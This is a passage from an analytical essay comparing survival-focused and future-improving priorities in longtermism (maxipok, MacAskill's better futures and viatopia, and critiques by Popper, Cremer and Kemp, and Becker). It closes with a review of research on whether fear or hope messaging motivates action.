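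(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

People can improve humanity's prospects by making survival more likely or by making the future better if people survive. Maxipok covers only the first.

In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the lock-in subtracts 0.05. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice, although it reduces expected value by 0.04. On these assumptions, it would be worthwhile only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

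The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but a rule of thumb can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter online version of the argument, wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist, before giving up the rule. He also suggested that most ways of permanently locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such losses already count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them is part of following maxipok. If he is right, the rule would go wrong only when the loss was permanent but moderate, like the 5% in the example.

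MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for expecting few moderate outcomes:

- Any decent society might gradually become a nearly ideal one. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.
- There might be a low ceiling on how good the future can be, so that most societies that survive end up close to it.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any likely alternative, so that only societies devoted to it would count for much. They remain undecided about this.

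They also argue that different groups might divide up the stars. If half the groups used their share extremely well and the rest wasted theirs, the total would be about half the possible value. Another commenter replied that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so people today could do little to change the total, and surviving until the division would matter most. Both arguments depend on how many groups there would be, which nobody can predict.

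Maxipok also has a practical advantage. As a third commenter pointed out, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent.

### Improving the future that survivors get

MacAskill has also made a positive case for working on the second part. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the goal into Surviving and Flourishing. In the accompanying supplement, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, treat expected value as approximately

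*S* × *F*,

where *S* is the chance of avoiding an almost total loss of value this century and *F* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The best future that people could feasibly reach has a value of 100%.

MacAskill's example assumes that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which he says is close to his own view.

| | Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
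| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all the risk adds two percentage points, while making sure survivors get the best feasible future adds 72. Raising the value of the survivors' future from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible adds as much as removing all the risk.

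The comparison leaves out how difficult each task is. Nobody can guarantee survival or a perfect future, so comparing small improvements is more useful. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% adds 0.2 points of expected value. The same effort would have to raise *F* from 10% to 10.25% to do as much good. Although that increase is small, no one knows how to measure it, let alone cause it. MacAskill suggests preventing a few people from gaining too much power, giving AI good values, and making careful decisions about space and the rights of digital minds. He considers doubts about whether such work is feasible the best argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

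He adds that a world that barely avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated or vulnerable. If a typical rescued world would be 5% as good as the best future, the gain from cutting the risk to 18% would be half as large. This estimate assumes that the rescue leaves those weaknesses in place, but better institutions might both reduce the risk and improve what comes afterwards.

The 10% figure matters most in the example, and it rests largely on a moral judgement. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war, and nature recovers. By ordinary standards, this sounds close to the best future anyone could want. They accept that, intuitively, no better future would be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it. MacAskill still thinks that much better futures may be possible, and that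 common-sense utopia may have only a small fraction of their value.

Suppose instead that survivors could expect a future worth 90% of the best. Removing the 20% risk would then add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only 8. Someone who is satisfied with common-sense utopia and expects survivors to reach it therefore has good reason to put survival first.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that putting a ceiling on value has strange consequences. How much good people can do today might depend on how well distant aliens live, since the aliens might already have brought the universe close to the ceiling. Badness seems to have no such limit, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. If so, even a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could outweigh the value of human survival. These are serious problems for a simple ceiling, but they don't show that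 common-sense utopia is worth only 10% of the best future.

Work on Flourishing must also have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to lock in values or institutions as to bring extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, restoring itself from backup copies if its goals changed. Groups that settled different stars could also keep those stars permanently if interstellar attacks were very difficult. One commenter doubted that an AI's goals would stay fixed, because it would keep learning and its concepts might shift. This is a useful objection to claims of permanence, but an institution could shape the future for a very long time without lasting forever.

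### A waystation instead of a destination

A nearly ideal future may be a narrow target, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviews researchers, that he has "no clue what that good society looks like". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for an intermediate state that puts society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction.

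He begins with things that would help a society whatever it wanted, as health and freedom of thought help an individual. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. The society would also keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. One version of this state is the "long reflection", a period of safety in which people work out together what kind of future they want. Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted the idea.

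Survival is part of viatopia, so supporters of viatopia and of maxipok can agree on many policies. They would disagree about the world government in the earlier example, because it achieves safety by closing off other futures.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that Ord's version is circular. He wants humanity to become safe from existential risk first and reflect on its potential afterwards. But an existential risk is partly a threat to that potential, so people can't be sure they are safe until they know what their potential is. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Ord writes that safety would give "us" time to think.

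Extinction is easy to judge, because it would end the reflection under almost any set of values. Policies that trade liberty for safety are harder to judge, and viatopia does not change that. Its goals can conflict, since making institutions stable enough to resist a coup may make them harder to reform. Someone would also have to decide which arguments count as better. Treating the list of goals as provisional leaves room to argue about these choices, but people would have to make some of them before any long reflection began.

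Other objections are practical. Readers of Forethought's newsletter worried that there might be too little time to think about good futures and too little public support for slowing down. Charbel Raphael doubts that any single framework is best. He suggests local experiments with different ways of living, money for the most urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. He considers a shared culture hard to achieve because shared values usually develop through history, not by design. Still, he thinks the United Nations Charter shows that countries can agree on common aims without becoming alike.

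### The case against utopian aims

The philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) makes the classic argument against planning an ideal society. Popper argued that science can't prove which ideal is right, so people who hold different ideals have no neutral way to settle their disagreement, and those in power will be tempted to use force. Rebuilding a whole society also takes a long time and hurts many people along the way. Its rulers come to treat complaints as obstacles, so they stop hearing about their mistakes. Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which people reform one institution at a time and check the results. In a later essay, *Utopia and Violence*, he added that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones.

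Expected-value reasoning can make this problem worse. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. No one could measure so small a reduction, but a leader who claimed to achieve it could use the same arithmetic to defend a policy that killed fifty million people.

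MacAskill replies that his argument does not require people to maximize good outcomes by any means, so they can think the long-run future matters enormously and still refuse to violate anyone's rights for it. He also says that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. These replies answer Popper's main complaint as long as people keep to those limits under pressure, but Popper argued from history that rulers with a grand enough goal often abandon such limits.

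MacAskill objects that piecemeal reform gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to gain security and wisdom. Popper's followers could answer that preventing a catastrophe is the kind of concrete task he recommended, and that people can compare two harms without imagining an ideal society. But Popper also relied on learning from mistakes, which is impossible if the first mistake kills everyone.

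Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the study of existential risk itself contains utopian values. They use the term "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of three beliefs: that technologically enhanced beings could have much better lives, that people should maximize the total amount of well-being, and that the long-run future matters most. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach a very high level of technology. A billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would therefore fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

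Few people would call both catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral views that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may be right, but think it risky to let a small group with unusual values define the dangers facing everyone. Someone who sees stagnation as a catastrophe may accept dangers from new technology that others would refuse.

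Ord's definition of existential catastrophe refers to humanity's long-term potential and leaves open what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that his book still describes that potential largely as enhanced humans and space settlement, so the neutral wording makes his values harder to see. They want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from which futures are worth having. Separating the two would avoid a common mistake in the media, which have reported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

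Their proposal would make estimates clearer, and people with very different hopes could use the results. Policy would still depend on values, because a government has to decide how much liberty or wealth to give up for a lower risk of extinction. A researcher who studied only extinction would miss a permanent worldwide tyranny, which nearly everyone would regard as a catastrophe.

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the visions themselves in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that technology billionaires and the thinkers around them promise impossible futures, and that humanity's greatest problems are social ones that technology can't solve. In *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review of Becker's book and one other, Ćirković (2026) replies that no future is possible unless people manage existential risks. He also counts social solutions as technology, so he rejects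 the division between social and technological problems. The dispute is therefore partly about what the word "technology" means. If it includes laws and institutions, Ćirković can say that technology will solve social problems, but Becker can still object that better machines won't.

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while wanting regulation to stop companies from building it. He makes the same complaint about Becker's warning that space settlement would use up resources, since Becker also thinks it won't happen. Neither position has to be a contradiction, because an impossible project can still waste a great deal of money, and companies can do harm while pursuing it.

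Becker and Ćirković are partly discussing different periods when they write about Mars. Becker writes that if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were coming, people would be safer on Earth than in a Mars base that needed supplies from Earth. Ćirković replies that later settlements will almost certainly support themselves, and will do so sooner if people start sooner. Becker is right about a base that can't survive alone, and Ćirković gives little evidence about how long settlements would depend on Earth.

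Becker admits that he doesn't know what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space. Ćirković treats this as a sign of intellectual bankruptcy. On Popper's view it isn't a failing, because people can reject a bad plan and work on present problems without a grand plan of their own.

### Whether hope or fear leads people to act

Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that fear is not enough to motivate people, and that they need hope as well. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on health and climate change.

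In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also described what people could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

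Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) were stricter in *Threatening Communication*, including only experiments that measured behaviour, and they found few suitable studies. In those, a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond to it, and the effect was 0.31 standard deviations. Making people feel more able to respond helped only when they also felt threatened, and the effect was then 0.71 standard deviations.

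Fear can also affect easy and difficult actions differently. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Information that aroused negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information online by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several reduced it.

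Hopeful news can make people complacent. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, found that a message about progress in limiting carbon emissions made climate change seem less risky and weakened people's motivation to act. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, distinguished hope that people will act from hope that God or nature will solve the problem. The first was associated with more support for climate policy and political action, and the second with less. This fits Romer's distinction between conditional and complacent optimism, though their survey can't show that either kind of hope caused the difference.

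A few studies concern larger dangers. In 2023 Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported a survey about a hypothetical Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Among people who had seen graphics about nuclear winter, the cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower in the US and 13% lower in Britain. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Both studies measured what people thought soon after seeing the material, not what they did later.

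The health findings carry over only partly to existential risk, because people have much less control over it than over their own health. If threatening messages work mainly when people feel able to respond, describing extinction more vividly will probably do little for most of the public unless the message also offers something useful to do. An official or an engineer at an AI company has more power to act, but may also have a career or business that depends on continuing the work.

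A vision of a wonderful future has the same weakness if it describes only the reward. *Letter from Utopia* urges readers to research and build but gives no specific task, and *Machines of Loving Grace* says much more about what AI might achieve than about what an ordinary reader could do. The studies of climate messages suggest that such writing is more likely to lead to action if it says that the good outcome depends on people's choices and shows them where to start.
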